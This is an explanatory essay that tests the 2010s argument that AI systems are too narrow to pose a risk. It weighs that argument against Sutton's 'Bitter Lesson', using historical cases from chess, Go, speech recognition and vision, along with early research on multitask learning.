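# General methods plus compute as a reply to the argument that AI systems are narrow

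## Why one model per task seemed to make AI risk remote

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people across the whole range of mental tasks. Some scientists and philosophers, including Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warned that such a system could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. Many AI researchers in the 2010s thought the warning was premature because every AI system that worked did only one job. The program that beat a world champion at Go, for example, could only play Go. A common reply is that general methods running on more and more computing power tend to overtake what people build by hand, as the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". People who cited Sutton often went further and expected the same methods at a larger scale to produce general systems.

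### How a network learns

Nearly all the systems in this dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as scores for "cat" and "bus". The arithmetic uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the output for a given input. The parameters start out random, so at first the outputs are useless.

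Training is the search for better values. An algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. If θ stands for all the parameters, f(x; θ) for the output on input x, and y for the right answer, the loss over N examples is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty on one example. Calculus gives the slope of L with respect to every parameter, and the algorithm moves each parameter a little way downhill: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), with η a small step size. Then it does the same again, often millions of times. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers. Nothing in it pushes a network towards abilities that do not lower the loss on the examples supplied.

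Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and the count rises with the size of the network and the number of examples. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the training of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

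Transfer is improvement on one task that comes from training on another, as when a person who speaks Spanish learns Italian quickly.

### One task, one network

The network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 classified photographs. The psychologist Gary Marcus reports in *Deep Learning* (2018) that it had 60 million parameters and was trained on about a million images sorted into roughly a thousand categories. It output only a score for each category, so it could not produce a sentence, and no amount of further training on labelled photographs would have enabled it to.

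A system that translated English into Chinese was trained on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and its loss measured errors in the Chinese words. So engineers who had a good image classifier and wanted a translator collected new data, designed a new network and trained it from scratch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) described this as the general rule, saying that each new problem domain needed its own training data, learning structure and code for preparing the input.

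A narrow system is a trained system that performs one task or one small family of tasks. By contrast, what governments now call general-purpose AI can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating and generating images (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2025*, 2025).

Some of these systems were narrow even within their own task. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had built a system that learned a large set of Atari video games with the same settings and played many of them at or above human level. But it learned each game separately. Marcus reports that a later DeepMind method, trained on the brick-breaking game Breakout, failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Reading systems were similarly fragile. When Robin Jia and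 Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a question-answering test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent.

### The narrowness argument

From this pattern people drew a conclusion about danger. Few of them set out every step, but the full inference runs like this:

1. Every successful AI system is narrow.
2. Breadth will not come from more of the same, that is, from applying existing techniques with more data, larger networks and faster computers.
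3. General AI therefore needs ideas that nobody has yet, and is far off.
4. Its dangers therefore need no attention now.

In 2015, hardly anyone disputed that the successful systems were narrow. But this alone proves little, because engineers wanted each system to do one job and supplied data only for that job. A network trained only on photographs would be narrow whatever its potential. The argument therefore needs premise 2 to get from a fact about existing systems to a forecast about future ones.

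Two kinds of evidence supported the argument that AI systems are narrow. The first was the field's record. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and said that many decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made little headway (reprinted in Robotics Law Journal, 2016). The second was evidence about how learning works, most of which came from Marcus.

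People who appeal to general methods and compute reject premise 2. They accept that the systems of the 2010s were narrow but deny that they had to stay that way. GPT-3 became the standard example because a single model, trained only to predict the next word of internet text, could do arithmetic, translation, anagrams and word analogies. Gwern observes that most researchers had expected such abilities to require complicated designs and special algorithms. If premise 2 is false, the claim that general AI needs unknown ideas loses its support, and one of the main reasons to expect a long delay is gone.

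The last step also has a weakness unrelated to compute. A distant danger can still deserve early work if that work takes long enough. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made this objection in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, November 2016), arguing that the risk should not be ignored just because general AI might be more than 25 years away.

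### Who argued it, and how much of it

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told GeekWire in 2016 that existential risk from AI had no foundation because "we haven't seen AI systems do anything rather than very narrow task." He explained more of his reasoning that October in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. Deep learning was unbeatable, he said, where there was a great deal of labelled data; the Go program AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions. But a student preparing for an exam does not get 30 million marked exams to study, and learns from advice, conversation and books. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it, and none scored above 60 percent on the multiple-choice questions.

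That test was good evidence that the systems of 2016 lacked breadth. To support the claim that breadth was far off, Etzioni surveyed fellows of the main American AI society. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people responded, 41 percent of those he asked. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. The most popular answer had no upper limit, so the survey supports "not soon" much better than the "hundreds of years" that Etzioni mentioned to GeekWire. But he also told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. He later published a list of warning signs that should change people's minds, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises. The signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that formulate their own learning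 problems.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was interviewed in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in February 2015. Asked to project forward 40 more years of faster computers and larger memories, he answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". This is premise 2 almost word for word, applied specifically to compute, but Ng based it on how poorly AI systems learned from data rather than on their narrowness. He said that translation systems had already taken in nearly all the matched English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

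Ng's example shows that people learn from less data than AI systems do, but not whether the less efficient method would stall. Stalling looked likely for translation systems trained on matched pairs of text, because the pairs were running out and faster computers would not produce more. GPT-3 later learned some translation from ordinary web text, which was far more plentiful. That way around the shortage is easy to miss if one pictures a separate data set for every task.

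Ng was blunter than Etzioni about the danger itself. He told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he did not know how to work on that productively today, any more than on overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, recorded him using the line again at a conference in March 2016. The comparison implies that early work would achieve nothing because nobody knows yet what the system will look like, and the date alone does not settle whether that is true.

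Brooks came closest to asserting the whole argument. He wrote his essay in September 2017, and MIT Technology Review published an edited version the next month as "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions". He wrote that current systems were "incredibly narrow" and that people overrated them because they judged machines the way they judge each other. A person who can recognize that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible, while a program that labels the photograph can only label more photographs.

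Brooks also disputed the idea that progress would simply continue, using the iPod as an example. The storage that $400 bought doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. On that trend, a 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 held 256 because customers had stopped needing more room for music. Brooks thought deep learning did not even have a trend behind it, and called it "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years to develop and that no one had predicted. He had made a similar point two years earlier in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks, 2015), where he granted that the new networks relied on massive computing power and very large data sets, but added that they relied critically on new scientific ideas.

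From this Brooks concluded that AGI was much further off than most pundits supposed. But if deep learning was an isolated event that nobody saw coming, then nobody could say how long the next such advance would take, and ignorance of the path is weak evidence that it is long. Brooks also had two other reasons for dismissing the danger, which would have to be judged separately even if AGI were ten years off. He thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing, and that people would meet many weaker and merely annoying machines first and adjust along the way.

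Marcus's January 2018 paper makes the most technical case for premise 2. It lists ten shortcomings of deep learning, which *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens to the list that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, drew up earlier in the same debate. Marcus traces several of them (the need for large amounts of data, the ease of fooling networks, and the trouble with open-ended inference and transfer) to a single fault, which he illustrates with an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network output 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. Adding more units and layers did not help.

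Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between examples they have seen and cannot extrapolate beyond the region those examples cover. He cited tests from 2017 in which newer networks still failed when a task required combining familiar parts in a systematic new way. He argued that the field therefore needed "different kinds of solutions" to reach AGI, and he suggested combining deep learning with the older AI of explicit symbols and rules. He gave no date for AGI. He mentioned catastrophe only in a parenthesis, as still the stuff of science fiction, and worried more that hype would lead to another collapse of funding. He was therefore not a proponent of the full narrowness argument.

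Marcus also conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing resources, there might be little need for any other technique. He objected that real data are never infinite, so a system will sooner or later meet something unlike its examples. That leaves open how much of what people do would resemble the examples if they came from nearly everything people have written. An experiment on three-layer networks copying even numbers could not answer that question.

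## What the bitter lesson says, and whether its history holds

People who think that general methods and more compute could make AI systems less narrow usually cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (13 March 2019), an essay of about a thousand words. Sutton works at the University of Alberta and is best known for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The essay contains no experiments; Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that methods that work on many problems, such as search and learning, eventually beat systems built on researchers' own knowledge of the task.

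His reasoning has five steps:

1. Compute keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers will have far more of it within a time only slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Researchers nevertheless tend to plan as if compute were fixed. On a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a system is to put in what people know about the task, and this always helps in the short term.
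3. In the long run the gains from built-in knowledge level off, and the knowledge even gets in the way.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which is to scale up search and learning.
5. Researchers should therefore build in only the means of discovery, and leave the discoveries to the system.

The length of a project matters because compute grows so quickly. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes Moore's law as a doubling of the computation available for a given cost every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the same money buys four to eight times as much compute after three years, and a hundred to a thousand times as much after ten. If a team's hand-written knowledge improves its system as much as ten times the compute would, the knowledge helps more than the growth in compute over three years, but much less over ten.

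Sutton thought that knowledge and compute usually conflict, though they don't have to. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-written knowledge also complicates a program, which makes it harder to scale later.

The advice in the last step goes further than the history supports. Sutton argued that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so nobody will ever finish writing down how space, objects or other agents work. One could accept his history and still think that a few well-chosen assumptions are worth building in. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an ICLR blog post, describes two ways researchers have read the essay. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, and the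 hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's four cases could support at most the soft reading.

### How search and learning use extra compute

A medical program made of fixed rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", takes a certain number of steps to reach an answer. A computer a thousand times faster will reach that answer a thousand times sooner but will not improve it. To improve the program's answers, a specialist has to write another rule and check that it does not conflict with the existing ones, and specialists' time does not get cheaper as quickly as computing power does.

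Search is different because there is always more to look at. If a player has about b legal moves in each position, a program that looks d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) has to examine roughly

N = bᵈ

positions. In chess b is about 35, so four half-moves mean 1.5 million positions and six mean 1.8 billion. Turned round, the formula gives d = log N / log b: every time the computer gets 35 times faster, the program can look one half-move further. A standard shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, and at best it doubles the depth for the same N. Nobody has to write anything new about chess to get the extra depth. Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, plotted the playing strength of several machines against how deep they searched, including one called Belle at every depth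 from four to eight half-moves, and treated search speed as a necessary condition for beating the world champion.

Learning uses compute differently. With more compute, researchers can train a larger network on more examples, and the network learns additional rules from the data. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft gave an early demonstration in 2001. Their programs had to choose between commonly confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". Correctly written text already contains the right answers, so training examples cost almost nothing. Researchers at the time usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and the accuracy of several simple learning methods was still rising at that size. They suggested that the field might do better to spend money on collecting text than on refining algorithms.

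Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google generalised the point in their 2009 article "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", arguing that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. This is close to Sutton's lesson but not identical, because using a billion words requires a source of those words as well as compute.

Search and learning both need more than compute. A search that stops after eight half-moves needs a way to judge the positions it has reached, and a learning program needs examples or feedback. In several of Sutton's cases, people supplied these.

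### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. Its 480 special-purpose chips examined about 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalled that most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game, were dismayed to lose to "brute force". Seven years after the match, Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, still attributed five decades of progress in chess mainly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimization, and hardly at all to anything that deserved to be called artificial intelligence.

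But Deep Blue contained a great deal of chess knowledge. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that it scored positions with about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. For example, a rook is worth more on a file that no pawn blocks. If a pawn blocked the file but could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus for an open file. Its designers thought this rule was critically important in the second game of the match. Many other features came from experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

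Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, described priorities that hardly fit the essay. "Chip speed is secondary", he wrote in his slides. He wanted to fit every evaluation term from the chess books onto one chip, and to add terms for every known weakness of computer players. His reason was that an earlier machine, Deep Thought, had played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has time to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, added that speed "remained important". Even the speed depended on knowledge of chess, since the circuit that generated moves was an eight-by-eight grid of cells, one for each square, wired to follow the way the pieces move.

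Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge, and the record supports this. Sutton's contrast applies to rivals who hoped to search less by reasoning as people do, but not to hand-written evaluation, which helped Deep Blue win the match. Programs that taught themselves chess from the rules alone, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, came two decades later. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach on 1997 computers would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

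### Go

The chess approach worked poorly in Go because a player has about 250 legal moves and nobody knew how to write a good scoring function for positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, used neural networks for both problems. One network identified promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the others, and another estimated who was winning.

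AlphaGo's designers first trained its move-suggesting network to imitate human players, using the 30 million positions that Etzioni mentioned, and then improved it by having the program play against itself. So the version that beat Lee relied on human experience, in the form of recorded games rather than written rules. In October 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

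Go is the best evidence in Sutton's essay. When the laboratory that built AlphaGo stopped training on human games, the program got stronger. The new version, AlphaGo Zero, still used some human knowledge, because its designers built in the rules and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. They also needed ideas that faster computers would not have supplied, especially a way to train one network on the results of its own searches. Sutton acknowledged part of this when he wrote that learning from self-play mattered as well as search. However, Go is unusually well suited to methods that use a lot of compute, because a program with the rules built in can generate as many games as the hardware allows and score each one perfectly.

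### Speech

The records of the 1970s speech recognition programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, do not support Sutton's account of it. He says that DARPA sponsored a competition in which some entrants used special knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. Others, he says, used newer statistical methods with much more computation, and won.

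DARPA's programme ran from 1971 to 1976. The target was a system that would understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misinterpret fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduced the results of the final systems:

| System | Average number of words the grammar allowed next | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech |
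|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| HWIM | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 105 | 76% | 92 |

The last two systems handled harder languages, so their error rates can't be compared with those of the others. But Harpy and Hearsay-II, both from Carnegie Mellon University, were tested on the same sentences, and Harpy made fewer mistakes with about a third of the computation. It was the only system that clearly met DARPA's target.

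Hearsay-II consisted of independent programs with different kinds of expertise, such as syllables, words or grammar. Each program posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard", where the others could extend or reject them. Harpy's designer instead put nearly all the knowledge into one network of 15,000 points, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. A simple search looked for the path that best matched the sound, dropping paths that matched much worse than the best one so far. The network came from a hand-written grammar, a set of pronunciations for each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet.

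Harpy was not a statistical system in Sutton's sense either. The methods he named, hidden Markov models, treat speech as a series of hidden states, such as the successive sounds of a word. Each state has a probability of leading to every other state and of producing each observable sound, and a program estimates these probabilities from recordings. Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, worked this way. Bruce Lowerre explains in his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, that his design kept a network of states but dropped Dragon's transition probabilities. Harpy did learn its sound templates and some of its pronunciations semi-automatically from recordings, though.

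The reasons Harpy won partly support Sutton. Erman and colleagues, who had built the losing system, thought Harpy was efficient enough to search a larger share of the possibilities, so it was less likely to discard the right answer early. They also credited its designer's much more thorough debugging and tuning, which was possible partly because test runs took less processing. Their third reason, which was unrelated to compute, was that Harpy had better rules for the joins between words.

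Participants remembered the contest differently. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Frederick Jelinek (2009) called Dragon "clearly the best" of the recognizers and Harpy the best of the rest, which agrees with Sutton. But Dragon does not appear in the 1976 comparison, and Jelinek had led the rival statistical group at IBM. Huang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Carnegie Mellon systems, grouped Harpy with Dragon because both searched for the best overall match under one simple principle, and contrasted the pair with Hearsay's cooperating experts.

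The statistical victory that Sutton had in mind took place mostly at IBM, which attended DARPA's meetings but did not compete. Jelinek recalled that the company took up speech because it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. His group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound A, the program chooses the string of words W that maximises

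P(A | W) × P(W),

where P(A | W) is the chance that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and P(W) is the chance that anyone would say them. For P(W) the group counted sequences of three words in a large body of text. A linguist colleague had promised to write "a little grammar" for the purpose and never did. Even so, Jelinek's team remained sure that grammar would beat their crude counts, and in 1987 they paid for a large collection of sentences with the grammar marked by hand, from which a program could learn it statistically.

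Over the following decades, speech recognition changed in the direction Sutton described. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science trace the maxim "There's no data like more data" to the IBM group. Huang and colleagues considered statistical learning, together with computing power and massive training data, the most significant force behind later progress. By 2014 developers were training recognizers on thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text. Developers removed human knowledge gradually, though. IBM's models still relied on pronunciation dictionaries, and when neural networks began to cut error rates around 2010, engineers first fitted them into the existing hidden Markov systems.

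### Vision

AlexNet, a photograph classifier, won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. A program made an error when the correct label was not among its five best guesses. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, credit the result to a huge labelled dataset, better network designs and the power of graphics processors.

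Earlier systems learned from examples only in their last stage. Engineers wrote procedures to describe each patch of an image, for instance by the directions in which brightness changed, and then trained a classifier on these descriptions. AlexNet learned the descriptions too. Networks of the same general kind had been used to recognize handwritten digits since around 1990, so AlexNet is a fairly good example of an old general method that won once it had enough compute and data.

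Sutton wrote that researchers had discarded all the older features and that modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is an important exception, because people built it in knowing that objects can appear anywhere in a photograph. The network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. People had also labelled the million or so photographs, and no amount of computing power would have replaced that work in 2012.

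### Whether Sutton picked the winners in hindsight

Sutton chose his four cases knowing how they had ended, so they cannot show how often the pattern holds. Nielsen gives some counterexamples. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. In factoring large whole numbers, human insight into algorithms has brought far more progress than faster computers. Nielsen answers the objection that these are not AI problems by saying that it amounts to defining AI as whatever hand-written programs do badly. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of calculating how subatomic particles behave, where ordinary deep learning was close to hopeless until researchers built in the symmetries of the problem.

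The lesson one draws from AI's history also depends on when one looks back. The history that Erman and colleagues summarised around 1980 supported almost the opposite lesson. The first problem-solving programs, such as the General Problem Solver, had used general methods that did not depend on the subject. The more recent successes, Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules, and Mycin, which diagnosed infections, depended on large amounts of specialist knowledge. According to *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), slow processors, little memory and few large datasets made it impossible to represent the world in detail, so programs had to reason explicitly from simplified models. If so, the older researchers made a reasonable choice for the computers they had, and Sutton's word for such work, "mistakes", is too harsh.

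Sutton could reply that his lesson is about the long run, and that 1980 was too early to judge. But he could say the same in any year. As Nielsen complains, "ultimately" might mean five years or a hundred, and a hand-built system that leads today never counts against the lesson. The lesson favours one kind of method over another but gives no date for its success, which seriously limits its use in a dispute about whether general AI is near or remote.

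A fairer test would cover a whole field instead of selected victories. Yousefi and Collins tried this with CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, randomly sampling about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024. Three language models read the titles and abstracts and scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five questions, including whether it favoured learning over human engineering and whether its method would improve with more compute. Scores on those two questions rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for preferring search to hand-made rules did not rise similarly.

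The study also tested whether papers closer to Sutton's principles attracted more citations. In 2015, the year with the strongest link, each extra point on the 50-point total was associated with about 15 percent more citations, and the total explained 17 percent of the variation in log citation counts. In most years it explained less than 10 percent of the variation, and in 2021 almost none.

This is weak evidence for the bitter lesson. Yousefi and Collins acknowledge that they had no human ratings to check the models against and that they looked only at abstracts from one conference. A deeper problem is that the scoring instructions named deep learning as an example of learning and hand-crafted features as an example of the opposite. Rising scores therefore mostly reflect deep learning's takeover of computer vision, which nobody disputes. Citations measure what other researchers found useful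 or fashionable, not which methods worked best with more compute.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) comes closer to measuring performance itself. It covers chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributes half or more of the improvement in each to computing power. The computing power used had grown by 38 to 145 percent a year since 1990, depending on the field, or between 25-fold and nearly 8,000-fold per decade. The share of improvement attributed to computing power includes the changes people had to make to algorithms to use the extra power, so it does not isolate the effect of hardware. It also does not separate general methods from specialised ones, since a weather model full of hand-written physics also improves on a faster computer.

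## Why a general method need not produce a general system

The argument that AI systems are narrow is about trained systems, not the methods that the bitter lesson is about. A method such as search or learning can be completely general even if every system it produces is narrow. A multitask system, by contrast, is a single trained system that performs many tasks without being retrained for each.

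In all four of Sutton's cases, the winning systems did a single job each. Sutton praised "general purpose methods" and wanted agents that "can discover like we can", so he may well have hoped for broad systems. But he never wrote that more compute would make one trained system do many tasks. Six months before his essay, a DeepMind team wrote of reinforcement learning at the time that "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not" (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*).

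### One algorithm, a new network for every game

DeepMind's Atari player, the deep Q-network or DQN, shows how this happens. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a network the last four screens of a game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each possible action the network outputs a number Q, its estimate of the points still to come if the player takes that action. A good estimate should agree with the estimate one step later:

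Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s is the current situation, a the action, r the points it earns at once, s′ the situation that follows, and γ a discount that makes later points count for less. The maximum is over the next actions a′. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. Nothing in the formula refers to paddles or submarines, so the same program can learn any game that has a screen and a score.

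Mnih and colleagues used one design and the same settings for seven games. The 2015 version played 49, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that it beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and scored above 75 percent of a professional player's level on more than half of the 49. They called DQN "a general purpose learning agent", which was true of the learning procedure. But each game needed its own training run, so a network trained on Boxing had learned nothing about River Raid. Each run took about a week on one graphics processor and 200 million frames of play, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015).

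AlphaZero is a better-known example. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) took the program that had learned Go without human games and removed most of what was specific to Go. The new network takes a position and outputs a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result. A search uses these outputs to look ahead, and arrives at better move probabilities π. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

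(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those found by the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. None of them is specific to chess. The team kept the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

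AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

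However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. Each network started with random parameters and trained for 700,000 steps. The chess network took in a board of 64 squares and its outputs represented chess moves, so it could not have taken a Go position, which has 361 points, as input. Ten times the compute might have produced a stronger chess player, but it would still have played only chess.

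### What else has to be true

To get from general methods to multitask systems, one needs at least four further premises:

1. Data covering many tasks exist, or are cheap to produce.
2. One training objective can cover all those tasks.
3. Transfer between tasks outweighs interference, which is the damage that learning one task does to another.
4. One joint model costs less than many separate ones, or is better enough to justify the expense.

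A programmer could combine three AlphaZero networks into one product with a menu. Its chess training would not improve its shogi, and it would be useless for any game not on the menu. It would also need something to choose the right network. The premises describe what it would take for a single network to do better.

By early 2019 researchers had evidence on all four, most of it from experiments published in the previous two years.

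### Data and a shared objective

Simulators could supply the data for games. Outside games, researchers who wanted a broad system had to combine data sets that others had built for single tasks.

*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) describes a network, MultiModel, that learned eight tasks: transcribing speech, classifying photographs, writing captions, parsing English sentences (working out their grammatical structure) and translating in four directions between English, German and French. Small input networks converted sound, pictures and text into a common internal format, and a shared body did most of the calculation. A command such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" specified the kind of output.

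A year later a team at the software company Salesforce found a neater way to put different tasks under one objective. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, rewrote ten language tasks as question answering. Every example had a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?", the context was an English sentence and the answer was the German one. One loss then served all ten tasks:

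L = −Σ log p(aₜ),

where p(aₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the correct word at place t in the answer. This was good evidence that a single objective could cover many tasks, at least where people could express both the task and the answer in words.

It was much weaker evidence about data. The team had chosen the ten tasks, and other researchers had already collected examples for each. The number of training examples ranged from 840,000 for extracting facts from text to 80 for working out what a pronoun refers to. Adding another task would usually have required another data set.

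McCann and colleagues also tested their network beyond the tasks on its list. After learning to classify film reviews as positive or negative, it classified Amazon and Yelp reviews with about 82 and 81 percent accuracy without further training. It also worked when the question offered "happy" and "angry" as the possible answers instead of "positive" and "negative". Translation into Czech was not on the list, and the network needed further training on Czech examples to do it, although it learned faster and reached better results than a network starting from random parameters. The network could therefore handle close variants of familiar tasks immediately, but it still needed new data and more training for new tasks.

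Ordinary text was a possible way around the shortage. McCann and colleagues noted that most of the success in sharing knowledge between language tasks had come from reusing parts of previously trained networks, including networks trained to predict text. Engineers normally then retrained these for each task. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, could attempt several tasks without this retraining, but Sutton's essay a month later did not mention GPT-2.

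### Transfer and interference

The formula for training shows how tasks can help or harm each other. Let g_A and g_B be the slopes (gradients) of the losses on tasks A and B with respect to the shared parameters. A small training step of size η for task A changes the loss on B by roughly

−η (g_A · g_B).

If the two slopes point in broadly the same direction, the product g_A · g_B is positive and the step for A also lowers the loss on B, which is called transfer. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the step raises the loss on B.

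Interference between tasks was a familiar problem. *Distral* (2017) reported that training on several tasks often lowered performance on individual tasks, probably because the gradients from other tasks acted as noise or because one task dominated the rest. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed removing the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's. They wrote that researchers still did not fully understand why learning many tasks was so much harder than learning one.

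MultiModel gave fairly encouraging results. Kaiser and colleagues compared it with copies of the same design trained on one task each. Joint training lowered accuracy on photographs from 67 to 66 percent and raised accuracy on English-to-German translation from 71 to 72 percent. The gains were larger where data were scarce, with accuracy on speech rising from 23 to 41 percent. Even an apparently unrelated task seemed to help. The network parsed 11.7 percent of sentences without any mistake when trained only on parsing, 12.7 percent when photographs were added, and 14.5 percent when trained on all eight tasks.

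These gains may not all come from transfer, because the joint network was also bigger. Its two largest layers each contained 240 small sub-networks, compared with 60 in the single-task versions. Kaiser and colleagues thought the tasks shared some basic computations. This is plausible for parsing and translation, but the experiment did not separate the effect of shared computations from the effect of extra size.

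The language decathlon is a cleaner comparison because the joint network had the same number of parameters as each of the ten separate networks. The table gives validation scores, each out of 100 but on different scales. The joint-training scores come from the most successful schedule, which began with question answering alone and then added the other tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
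|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 87,599 | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| English-to-German translation | 196,884 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Summarization | 287,227 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Inference between sentences | 392,702 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Judging film reviews | 6,920 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 6,414 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Extracting facts | 840,000 | 15.6 | 34.7 |
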